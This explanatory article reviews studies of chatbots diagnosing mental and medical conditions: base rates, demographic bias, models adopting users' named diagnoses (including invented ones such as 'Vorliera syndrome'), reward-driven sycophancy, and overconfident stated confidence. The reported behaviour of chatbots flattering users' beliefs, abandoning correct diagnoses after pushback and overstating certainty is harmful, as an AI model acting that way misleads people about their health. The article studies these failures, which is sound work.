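The model is equally good in every row. At a base rate of 5%, a positive verdict is still informative, because it raises the probability of the condition from 5% to 29%. But it should lead to a proper assessment, since the person probably doesn't have the condition.

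People who ask a chatbot whether they have ADHD are probably more likely to have it than people picked at random. How much more likely depends on why they ask. Someone who has struggled at school and at work since childhood belongs in a higher row of the table than someone who recognised themselves in an ADHD video last week.

An open question such as "what's wrong with me?" also makes a false positive more likely, because the model can wrongly suggest any of many disorders. If it considers ten, with a specificity of .90 for each and independent errors, it would correctly rule out all ten for only 35% of people who have none of them (0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

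### Interviews that include people without a disorder

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test. In interviews, 555 participants described stressful experiences, how they coped and who supported them. They also had a separate structured diagnostic interview. Among them, 14.6% had major depression, 22.5% had PTSD, 27.0% had an anxiety disorder and 51.7% had at least one current disorder. Five models read the interviews about stress and answered yes or no for each condition.

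The best result was GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy of .86 for depression. But 85.4% of the participants weren't depressed, so a program that always answered "no" would have been about as accurate. The researchers also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the yes-or-no verdicts and diagnoses. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, and no model exceeded .38 for any condition.

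That ceiling implies that GPT-4.1 Mini missed more than half of the depressed participants. If it had found 33 of the 81 and wrongly flagged 30 people without depression, its accuracy would have been .86 and its coefficient .38. If it had found many more at the same accuracy, the coefficient would have been above .38.

The figures also show that assuming a specificity of .90 can be generous. GPT-4o Mini was right about whether a participant had an anxiety disorder 49% of the time, and 73% of participants had none. Its specificity was therefore at most .67 (.49 / .73), and it was that high only if every correct answer was about someone without an anxiety disorder.

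The best accuracy at judging whether a person had any disorder was .65. About half the participants had one, so giving everyone the same answer would have been right about half the time. All five models worked from interviews that never asked directly about symptoms, and several of the models were small, so a strong current chatbot would probably do better with a user who describes their symptoms.

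To find out why GPT-4.1 Mini missed cases, Zhu and colleagues examined the short explanations it wrote before each verdict. Its explanations averaged 6.3 symptom words when it missed PTSD, compared with 4.7 when it detected it. For missed anxiety disorders, the explanations also had more words about coping, support and normal functioning. The researchers suggest that the model identified the symptoms but gave them less weight when a person seemed to be coping. This would be a serious flaw, because people can hold down a job and still have PTSD.

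The extra symptom words in missed cases may partly come from longer lists of symptoms that the model thought were absent, since a keyword search can count those too. The paper's example of a "no" verdict refers to "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness", which contains three symptom terms (anhedonia is a loss of pleasure).

### Seven life stories

Unlike these tests, *Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) compared models with clinicians on the same text. It used interviews in which seven Polish people told their life stories. Three had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods, relationships and self-image. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves grandiosity, a need for admiration and a lack of empathy. The seventh was a healthy volunteer. Three psychiatrists, three psychotherapists and 16 models read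 the transcripts, and the models assessed each person three times.

The clinicians and the 16 language models each gave a diagnosis and rated its severity. Across both tasks, the two Gemini Pro models scored 65% and the clinicians 44%. Some of Gemini's lead may be luck, because the researchers picked out the best performers from the 16 models after seeing the results. On diagnosis alone, 12 of the 16 models scored 57%, and the clinicians averaged 51%.

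A score of 57% is 12 correct answers out of 21. A model would get this score if it always recognised the three borderline patients and the healthy volunteer and always missed the three narcissistic patients. The models' combined results come close to this pattern. The models identified borderline personality disorder in 98% of the trials with borderline patients, but only 73% of their borderline diagnoses were correct. They identified narcissistic personality disorder in 3.5% of the trials with narcissistic patients. The clinicians identified fewer of the borderline cases (67%), but they made no false borderline diagnoses and identified a third of the narcissistic cases.

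The models made roughly 50 false borderline diagnoses. Nearly all of these must have been for the narcissistic patients, because the models called the healthy volunteer healthy in 42 of 48 trials. The models also diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times, although none of the seven had it. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake, calling ill patients healthy in 10 of 18 trials.

Drożdż and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them less likely to call someone a narcissist. They point out that the models rated the severity of the narcissistic cases correctly more often than the clinicians did (41% against 22%), so the models had often picked up signs that something was wrong. The text itself may also make narcissism hard to detect. Even the clinicians missed two thirds of the narcissistic cases, and models detected hostility poorly in the video diaries too, probably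 because people rarely describe themselves as hostile.

The clinicians hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was .11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is low even for mental health practitioners, whose agreement *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models* (Fong and Esposito, 2026) describes as often poor to moderate. The clinicians had only a transcript and could not ask questions or observe the patients, whereas the four experts behind each reference diagnosis had worked with people in their care. Outperforming these clinicians therefore does not show that a model would outperform clinicians in their normal work.

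The two groups also justified their answers differently. The clinicians wrote briefly, focused on how patients saw themselves, other people and time, and sometimes said they lacked the information for a reliable diagnosis. The models wrote long explanations full of words such as "patterns", "persistent" and "rigid", and never withheld a diagnosis for lack of evidence. Polished writing did not reliably indicate accuracy. Llama 3.3 tied for third place even though its Polish was poor and included nonexistent words.

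Seven cases are too few to show who is better. Gemini 3 Pro got five of the seven diagnoses right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 96%. Repeating each case three times shows whether a model is consistent, but doesn't add patients. The study included only one healthy person, so it provides almost no evidence of how often these models would diagnose people who are well.

### Whether gender and ethnicity change the diagnosis

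In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) gave GPT-4o first-person descriptions of ADHD symptoms and had it match each one to "women", "men" or "basketball". They included "basketball" to catch meaningless answers. Among the valid answers, GPT-4o chose women for 80% of the descriptions of inattention and 93% of those that combined inattention with hyperactivity. When the options were first names instead, it chose a female name for 39% of the inattention descriptions and 61% of the combined ones.

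The researchers compared these figures with a Dutch clinical sample in which 59% of adults with mainly inattentive ADHD and 61% of those with the combined type were women. They suggest that the words "women" and "men" may trigger an overcorrection learned from training against bias. But the order of the options could also explain much of the difference. "Women" always came before "men", while the male name always came before the female one, so a preference for the first option would push the results in the directions they found.

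The task also differs from diagnosis because GPT-4o had to guess a gender from symptoms, whereas a user gives their symptoms, and perhaps their gender, and asks whether they have ADHD. A model could associate ADHD with women and still be more likely to diagnose it in a man who described the same problems.

A better test keeps the symptoms fixed and changes only the patient's identity. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, did this with 1,152 invented vignettes and ten model configurations. When the vignette clearly described anorexia, the models almost always diagnosed it, whoever the patient was. When the vignette was ambiguous, they diagnosed anorexia only 24% of the time, and the patient's identity made a large difference. The odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients, and 9.6 times as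 high for Latine patients, as for White patients. The odds of an anorexia diagnosis were 2.9 times as high for Asian patients as for White patients, and less than half as high for women as for men.

Odds ratios make differences in probability sound larger than they are. Suppose models diagnosed depression in 30% of White patients. Odds 6.1 times as high would mean a probability of about 72% for Black patients, or 2.4 times as likely. That is still a large gap between people with identical symptoms. Because the vignettes were deliberately ambiguous, the study can't show which group got the wrong diagnosis, but it shows that ethnicity influenced the answer when the symptoms left room for doubt. Users' own descriptions are probably closer to the ambiguous vignettes than to the clear ones.

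This may help explain why other studies found less bias. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) presented ten cases to four models with the patient's race stated, implied or left out. Diagnoses barely changed, but the models often proposed worse treatments when the case indicated race. With only ten cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on diagnosis.

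An audit by Pendse and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 97 training cases and varied the patient's identity across 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o found at least one correct diagnosis in 83% of cases and added one not listed for the case in 70%. Its accuracy was higher for women and lower for non-binary people, and did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity. But it diagnosed antisocial behaviour and cultural bereavement (grief over the loss of one's culture) only in patients of colour. An accuracy score can miss this kind of bias if it counts correct diagnoses but ignores any others the model added.

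A model's accuracy can also differ between groups when the model isn't biased. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy for depression was .91 for men and .82 for women. If fewer of the men were depressed, a model that usually answered "no" would be right more often about men even if it treated both sexes identically. A different mix of patients could also explain why GPT-5 Mini's accuracy for anxiety disorders was .69 for White participants and .56 for others, and why models diagnosed elderly patients more accurately than younger ones in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity and specificity for each group would show whether the models missed more cases or raised more false alarms in one group, or whether the groups differed only in their mix of patients.

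## What changes when the user names the diagnosis first

In the diagnostic tests described so far, models mostly had to choose a diagnosis themselves. Many users suggest one, as in "I think I have ADHD, do you agree?" A "yes" from the model can then mean several things.

### Agreement, evidence and sycophancy

The user may be right. Someone who has lost things and missed deadlines since primary school, at home as well as at work, may have correctly worked out that they have ADHD. If the model would have suggested ADHD from the description alone, it doesn't agree just because the user named the diagnosis first.

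The user's belief can also be evidence. People know things about themselves that they leave out of a message, so ADHD is probably somewhat more common among people who suspect it than among people who describe the same symptoms without suspecting it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

odds after hearing the belief = odds from the symptoms × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the user would be to name the condition if they had it than if they didn't. Suppose the symptoms alone make ADHD 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4. If people with ADHD are twice as likely to say "I think I have ADHD" as people with the same symptoms but no ADHD, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds double to 2 to 4, or 33%. The model should treat ADHD as a little more likely, but the user still probably doesn't have it.

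Repeating the belief adds almost no evidence, because the statements come from the same source. A model that treated three statements as independent evidence would double the odds three times, from 1:4 to 8:4, which is a probability of 67%.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or validate a user more than the evidence supports. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions: the user expresses a belief or preference, the model's answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer worse, for instance by dropping a caveat or ignoring an alternative. Under these conditions, a reply like "that sounds exhausting" is not sycophantic because it only expresses empathy. Nor is a model sycophantic if it changes its answer because the user adds new evidence, such as that a teacher noticed the same problems when the user was seven.

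The second condition is hard to check in a single conversation because nobody can see what the model would have answered if the user hadn't named a label.

### Why a test has to keep the symptoms fixed

To measure how a user's belief about the diagnosis affects a model's verdict, a test should give the model the same symptoms several times and change only the stated belief. If the symptoms also change, the test can't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the symptoms.

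Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had a simulated patient discuss 1,273 cases from US medical licensing questions with a model. The patient either gave a balanced account or believed in a wrong diagnosis and emphasised whatever fitted it. The biased account lowered the accuracy of all six models, by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

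Real patients slant their accounts, so this is a reasonable estimate of the combined effect in older models. But a slanted description could mislead even a model that gave the patient's opinion no weight. Zuo and colleagues also point out that over a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief. This is weaker evidence of conformity than it sounds, because each case had three wrong options, so a third of random errors would match anyway, and the researchers chose the most plausible wrong option as the patient's belief.

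### Nine models and 1,391 medical cases

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) rewrote 527 cases from medical exam questions and 864 from case reports as patients' own accounts. A model read each account and listed its five most likely diagnoses, rating its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Another language model then played the patient and pressed a belief for three turns. To keep the symptoms fixed, the researchers told it not to add symptoms, test results or history. The first model updated its list after every turn. The researchers ran each conversation five times.

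The patient's belief came in five versions:

- the correct diagnosis
- a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one
- a real disease unrelated to the case
- a problem with an unrelated organ
- an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome"

Four personas argued for the belief. One was anxious and had read about it online, one couldn't face the model's diagnosis and wanted a milder one, one reported that other AI systems disagreed, and one claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed for years. Two others named no diagnosis. One asked only practical questions, and the other expressed vague doubt, such as "are you sure?"

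The main outcome was *belief adoption*, in which a model replaces its leading diagnosis with the one the user named, without new evidence. On average across the nine models, this happened in 23.2% of conversations about a false belief, and in 32.1% when the false belief was close to the truth. These figures exclude the unrelated organs, because an organ isn't a diagnosis. In another 19.5% of conversations, the model dropped its first diagnosis for a third one that the user hadn't mentioned.

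Seven of the nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and some were small or old, so the average is a poor guide to what most chatbot users would see. Manoranjan and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna because they were the free-tier models of the two most widely used chat assistants. Claude adopted a close false belief in 10.7% of conversations and GPT in 15.7%. Claude never adopted an invented disease and GPT did so 2.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Google's open-weight Gemma-3-27B.

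In one of the Gemma conversations, a 60-year-old man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years described his breathlessness and chest X-ray. Gemma correctly put silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust, at the top of its list with a confidence of 5. The patient replied that silicosis "would destroy my life" and asked whether it could be Vorliera syndrome, which doesn't exist. Gemma immediately moved Vorliera syndrome to the top, and a turn later gave it a confidence of 5. Gemma had put the name of a real lung disease in brackets after the invented one, so it may have been relabelling a real alternative, but the patient would still have left with a made-up diagnosis.

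Bayes' rule helps determine how much of this is sycophancy. If a model gives its own diagnosis a 45% chance and the patient's a 35% chance, the patient's belief needs a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 to reverse the order, so some of the switches to close false beliefs could be reasonable. If the model gives its own diagnosis 80% and the patient's 2%, the ratio must exceed 40, and something the patient read on a forum isn't evidence that strong. No ratio can justify switching to an invented disease, so those cases are the clearest evidence of sycophancy, although they are the least realistic in the study.

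### Who objects, and how

Models most often adopted the belief of the patient persona who claimed to have a rare disease. On average, they adopted this belief in 43.0% of conversations and changed their leading diagnosis in 85.7%. Llama-3.1-8B adopted the belief in 71.1% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 9.3%. For the other three personas with a belief, average adoption ranged from 12.6% to 21.9%.

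Part of that gap may be reasonable. Manoranjan and colleagues count everything the patients add as clinically uninformative, but this patient reports a long illness that many doctors have failed to explain, which makes a common, easily recognised disease less likely. That history doesn't support the particular disease the patient names, so it could justify lower confidence in the model's own answer better than it could justify adopting the patient's.

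A patient who only expressed doubt changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, more than most of the patients who argued for a diagnosis. When the patient asked only practical questions, the diagnosis changed in about 16% of conversations on average. Doubt may have this effect because it names no disease that the model can compare with the symptoms and reject. Offering a different diagnosis is then possibly an easy response.

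The table shows how often eight of the models changed their leading diagnosis, and their accuracy on the exam cases before and after a patient insisted on a false belief close to the correct diagnosis.

| Model | Changed after practical questions | Changed after bare disagreement | Changed after a close false belief | Accuracy before | Accuracy after a close false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
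| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 48% | 30% | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 63% | 42% | 43% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6% | 43% | 34% | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9% | 48% | 40% | 45% | 34% |
| MedGemma-27B | 5% | 41% | 48% | 46% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6% | 92% | 79% | 40% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 79% | 65% | 48% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 95% | 80% | 29% | 7% |

The ninth model, Mistral-7B, changed its diagnosis in about 60% of conversations even when the patient only asked practical questions, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of pressure.

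Asking "are you sure?" is a bad way to check a chatbot's diagnosis, because a changed answer is little evidence that the first one was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5, the most accurate model in the study, still changed its answer about half the time when a patient kept doubting it. Users don't have to be very persistent either. When they pressed a specific belief, at least 70% of the changes in every model except Gemma came right after the first objection.

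All nine models lost accuracy on the exam cases. When the patient stated a false belief close to the correct diagnosis, the loss ranged from 11.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B to 31.9 for Gemma, with Claude at 11.6. The most accurate models did not lose less than the others. Counting only how often a model adopts the patient's diagnosis would understate the harm, because a model can also drop a correct diagnosis for a third one that is equally wrong.

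When patients named the correct diagnosis, models switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in anywhere from 6.7% of conversations (Claude) to 51.9% (Llama-3.1-8B). But Llama adopted correct beliefs only 4.9 percentage points more often than close false ones, and for Gemma the difference was 1.4 points. These two models agreed with correct patients largely because they tended to agree with patients whether or not they were right.

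Some models abandoned a correct diagnosis while the patient was arguing for it. Claude kept 75.0% of its correct diagnoses when the patient named the correct disease, and 79.4% when the patient named a similar but incorrect one. Manoranjan and colleagues suspect that some personas objected to the model's answer even when it matched their own belief. For example, the patient who couldn't face the diagnosis was scripted to reject whatever the model said. If they are right, the models were responding more to the fact that the patient objected than to what the patient said.

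### Whether confidence protects a diagnosis

Manoranjan and colleagues found that models were harder to sway when they were confident in a diagnosis, but only up to a point. Of the diagnoses Claude had given the highest confidence rating, 5, it abandoned 6.6% when the patient asked practical questions, 18.9% when the patient named a diagnosis, and 42.0% when the patient simply disagreed. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 93.5% of its top-rated diagnoses after simple disagreement.

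The ratings contain little information, because the models rated nearly every leading diagnosis 4 or 5. For six of the open models, the researchers therefore also calculated each diagnosis's probability from the model's internal numbers. They then compared the fifth of conversations with the highest certainty to the fifth with the lowest. The models dropped the more certain diagnoses less often, but the difference was much smaller when the patient named a diagnosis. After simple disagreement, they dropped 46.0% of the most certain diagnoses and 75.3% of the least certain ones. When the patient named a diagnosis, the figures were 40.7% and 48.9%.

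These are general medical cases, not psychiatric ones, and many include scans or test results that a person asking about their mood wouldn't have. The accounts contain clinical terms that few patients would use, such as the "reticulonodular infiltrate" on the glass worker's X-ray. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, used simulated patients and tested only English. Chatbots don't normally have to rank five diagnoses after every message, and they can tell the user to see a doctor, which the experiment's format discouraged.

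### A direct test with ADHD

There is little direct evidence about psychiatric labels, and the most relevant study concerns ADHD. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When conviction outpaces evidence*, wrote 24 scenarios about adults with attention problems. In eight, further details made ADHD more likely; in another eight, the evidence remained insufficient; and in the last eight, a different explanation emerged, such as poor sleep, anxiety or burnout.

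Every scenario had two versions with the same opening message. In the first, the user then gave clinically useful information. For example, a user who procrastinated over boring tasks later explained that they had no such problem as a child and were coping well. In the second, the user instead grew more convinced that they had the condition. They reported a positive online screening test, then said they recognised themselves in ADHD content, then expressed more certainty, and finally asked the model to confirm the diagnosis.

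ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5 Instant), Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese chatbot Doubao produced 1,440 responses. Two raters judged whether each response expressed more certainty than the information justified. Responses were more likely to be overconfident when the user's conviction grew than when the evidence did, mostly in the scenarios where ADHD was doubtful. When users supplied real evidence, such as a developmental history, the chatbots generally adjusted their answers in the right direction, but they also responded to conviction as if it were evidence.

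A positive screening test is the only addition that deserves some weight. Qin and colleagues cite primary care figures in which only 12% to 22% of people who screen positive on a widely used adult ADHD questionnaire have ADHD. They therefore accepted "ADHD is possible, get an assessment" as a proper response to a positive screen, but nothing stronger.

The study doesn't completely isolate the effect of the user's conviction. By the last turn, the prompts from convinced users averaged 106 words and mentioned ADHD about six times, compared with 67 words and about one mention in the other version. Only the convinced users asked outright for confirmation. Models also had more ways to fail with convinced users, since a model can't mistake a screening result for a diagnosis unless the user mentions the result. The raters could tell from the responses which version they were reading. The study does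 establish that the convinced users' prompts as a whole, which are fairly realistic, lead chatbots to overstate the case for ADHD.

The researchers opened a new chat for every turn and gave the model only the user's messages, not its own earlier answers. This may have made the test too easy, because in a normal conversation a remark from the model such as "that does sound like ADHD" stays in the chat and may influence everything that follows.

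### Users who want to hear that nothing is wrong

Some users hope to avoid a diagnostic label. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users who had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims. The two aims relevant here were to get the chatbot to confirm a belief and to get it to play down symptoms. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

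*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, later published in *Nature Medicine*, includes the instructions for these users in its supplement. One has time-consuming rituals and distressing obsessions and presents them as "just being careful". Another has friends or clinicians who suspect mania, and wants the chatbot to agree that they are merely driven. The users who seek confirmation want the chatbot to agree that, for example, they are a burden or under surveillance. None of them proposes a diagnosis, so the study doesn't measure belief adoption. The users who play down their symptoms come closest to proposing one, because they offer an ordinary explanation instead of a disorder.

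The chatbots' responses were most concerning with users who had signs of psychosis or mania and least concerning with those who had OCD. Playing down symptoms was a particular problem in mania, which is unfortunate because people in a manic state often feel wonderful and see no need for help. Concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on and was less common in newer models, apart from the Grok models.

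The University of Oxford emphasizes in its announcement that the simulated users deliberately put the chatbots under stress, so the results don't show how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use. In an experiment in the published study, the researchers also replaced a single concerning response early in a conversation, and the later exchanges became safer. This suggests that a chatbot's earlier answers influence its later ones, a possibility that the ADHD study excluded by design.

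### Whether psychiatric labels are harder to resist

Models probably adopt users' beliefs more readily for psychiatric labels than they did in the medical cases. No blood test or scan can contradict a user who says they have ADHD or bipolar disorder, and most of the evidence comes from the user, who has already drawn a conclusion from it. Psychiatric disorders also share many symptoms, so a wrong label will often be close to the correct diagnosis, and the models adopted close false beliefs most often. Disagreement can also seem unkind, because telling someone that they may not have been traumatised can sound like questioning their account of their own life, which telling them that their gallbladder is fine does not.

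There are also reasons to expect less sycophancy when the user names a psychiatric diagnosis. A chatbot can always reply that only a proper assessment can settle the question, which is usually true of such diagnoses. Developers may also have taken more care with mental health than with other subjects. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found less sycophancy on mental health and medical topics than on hobbies and relationships, and they suggest that safeguards are the reason.

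The first set of reasons seems more persuasive for labels that describe common experiences, such as ADHD, autism or trauma, because almost anyone can find examples in their own life. Other diagnoses have at least one definite requirement the model can ask about, such as a manic episode for bipolar I disorder. This is a prediction, and a fair test would give models the same psychiatric history with the correct label, a similar but wrong label, an unrelated label and no label.

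### "Is my ex a narcissist?"

A further problem arises when the user diagnoses someone else, such as an ex, because the model has only the user's account and no response from the other person. The user chooses which incidents to report and describes the other person's motives as they appeared from outside, often after a painful break-up. Even if everything in the message is true, it may be a very unrepresentative sample of the relationship.

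How strongly a user's message supports the diagnosis depends on how often people would write the same message about an ex who doesn't have the disorder. Suppose that 5% of the exes people ask about have narcissistic personality disorder, and that 90% of users with such an ex would describe selfish and hurtful behaviour. Suppose 60% of the other users would too, since they are also angry. Out of 1,000 users, 45 would give that description of an ex with the disorder, and 570 would give it of an ex without it. The description raises the probability of the disorder from 5% to only about 7%.

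Asking the user for more examples won't necessarily help, because the same user will select them in the same way. It would be better to ask about things that don't fit the label, such as times when the ex apologised or looked after someone, and how the ex behaves with friends and colleagues. Even then, the user sees only part of the ex's life. A clinician would normally decline to diagnose someone they had never met.

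It is unclear how often chatbots confirm such labels. Manoranjan and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models tend to take the user's side. Dubois and colleagues found that relationship questions were among those that drew more sycophancy, and a question about an ex probably counts as one. Models rarely recognised narcissistic personality disorder from patients' own life stories, but that result may not apply when an angry former partner lists symptoms and names the disorder.

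### Why some models give in more than others

One general cause lies in how developers train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. In the standard idealised version of this process, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β controls how closely the model must stick to its old behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, and agreeing earns a reward that is higher by β. After training, it will agree about 64% of the time (0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6)). Nobody has to want a sycophantic model for this to happen. It is enough that raters like agreement slightly more on average. Dubois and colleagues cite a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues that identifies this link between agreement and reward as a cause of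 sycophancy.

Medical training appears to help. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with additional medical training, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a close false belief, compared with 79.2% for Gemma. It still adopted the invented disease in about a quarter of conversations. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so the benefit might not carry over to others. Within the Llama family, larger models did better, but the choice of family mattered more than size. Qwen3.5-9B kept its diagnosis more often than Llama-3.3-70B, which is nearly eight times as large.

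Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, especially when the user states a false belief. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on answers rewritten to sound more empathetic and friendly. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on the plain questions and 11 points higher when the user also stated a false belief.

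The warm models' errors increased more than the originals' when users expressed emotion. When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', even if the users stated no belief. The gap was 12.1 points when messages combined an emotion with a false belief. People who ask whether they are depressed will often express both.

To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. But the researchers created these warm models for the experiment, and commercial developers may use methods with smaller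 side effects.

### Asking instead of telling

Dubois and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how users' wording affects sycophancy in chatbots. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, ten of them about mental health, and turned each into ten statements that varied in certainty and point of view, from a plain claim to "I am convinced that…". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them, and two language models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

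Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points out of 15. Among the statements, plain claims produced the least sycophancy and convictions the most. "I believe" produced only slightly more than "the user believes", so pretending to ask on behalf of a friend probably won't reduce sycophancy much.

Part of the gap between questions and statements exists because the scores measure things like excessive agreement and reluctance to disagree, and a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. A low score doesn't mean the answer was right, since the researchers chose questions without clear answers.

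A second experiment is more useful because the user always made a statement. The model's answers were less sycophantic when it first rewrote the statement as a question than when it was told not to be sycophantic. They were less sycophantic still when one model rewrote the statement and another answered the question, probably because the second model never saw how committed the user was.

Zuo and colleagues likewise found that instructions such as telling the model to watch for patient bias gave small and inconsistent improvements. Handing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, raised accuracy with biased patients by about 10 to 39 points for most models. Some of that gain may be because o1-mini is better at medical questions.

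In its *Ask Don't Tell* summary, the UK AI Security Institute advises users to ask whether something is true instead of stating a belief. This only partly helps with a diagnosis, because "Do I have ADHD?" still names the label. "What could explain this?" avoids the label, but open questions carry a higher risk of false positives.

A user can also run a rough version of the controlled test by describing the same symptoms in two new chats, with the memory feature off, and naming the suspected diagnosis in only one. If they suspect ADHD and the model lists it first only in the chat that mentions it, their suggestion probably produced the verdict. If the model lists ADHD first in both chats, the suggestion wasn't needed, but the model may still be wrong for the same reasons it can be when nobody names a diagnosis.

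## Why an unfounded verdict can sound convincing

Few users will test a verdict by opening two fresh chats. Most will judge it by how sure the model sounds, how good its reasons seem and whether the description feels right, and a verdict with no basis can do well on all three.

Advice from an AI can change people's judgments. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people made a diagnosis, heard a recommendation from an AI voice assistant and then made a final decision. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the assistant contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Changing a diagnosis is sensible if the advice is good, so these figures measure the assistant's influence, not people's mistakes. An assistant with that much influence should sound uncertain when the evidence is poor.

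### What good calibration looks like

*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. If only 65 are right, the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points. A single wrong verdict at 90% confidence doesn't show overconfidence, because about one in ten such verdicts should be wrong.

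Researchers often summarise the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy as the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose one group has 100 verdicts and a gap of 25 percentage points. In a second group, the model gives 50 verdicts with 60% confidence and gets 30 right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is then (100 × 25 + 50 × 0) / 150, or about 17 percentage points.

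A model can be well calibrated without its verdicts being useful. If 5% of the people who ask about ADHD have it, a model that gave each of them a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but none of them would learn anything about their own case.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure") and the confidence its behaviour suggests. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another, and chatbot users normally see only the wording and the behaviour.

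The confidence a model states can be much less reliable than its internal probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which used general questions, the calibration error was 16 to 27 percentage points for stated confidence and 3 to 11 points for confidence based on internal probabilities. Part of the difference arose because the researchers had adjusted those probabilities to improve their calibration, but chatbot users don't get that adjustment.

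### GPT-4o's confidence in its personality scores

Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tested GPT-4o's stated confidence in its personality judgments. They gave it essays by 2,347 psychology students and Twitter messages from 294 people, most of whom had contributed 100 messages. The model scored each Big Five trait on an eleven-point scale from −0.5 to +0.5 and rated its confidence in each score from 0 to 1. The researchers ran everything four times and averaged the results.

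The table shows the model's average confidence and the correlation between its scores and people's own questionnaire scores.

| Trait | Confidence, essays | Correlation, essays | Confidence, tweets | Correlation, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .73 | .27 | .80 | .10 |
| Neuroticism | .82 | .29 | .70 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .66 | .24 | .66 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | .68 | .28 | .66 | .22 |
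| Openness | .71 | .25 | .79 | −.03 |

The model's scores correlated about half as strongly with people's own answers for tweets (.14 on average) as for essays (.27), but its average confidence was .72 for both. With tweets, the model was most confident about extraversion and openness, the two traits with the lowest correlations. The correlation for openness was essentially zero.

When the model judged essays, its confidence was highest for neuroticism. It ranked the writers slightly better on that trait than on the others, but its scores were far too high. They averaged 0.36, while the students' own scores averaged −0.01, a difference of nearly four steps on the eleven-point scale. Giving every student the group's average would have halved the typical error.

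Confidence was also higher for higher scores, although these were no more accurate. A user told they are extremely open may therefore get a more confident answer than one told they are about average.

Piastra and Catellani then gave the model fewer and fewer tweets from each person. The correlations fell towards zero, as they should with so little text. The model's confidence also fell, but stayed fairly high. In an article for 360info, Catellani describes this as a blind spot that could have real consequences in recruitment, therapy and education.

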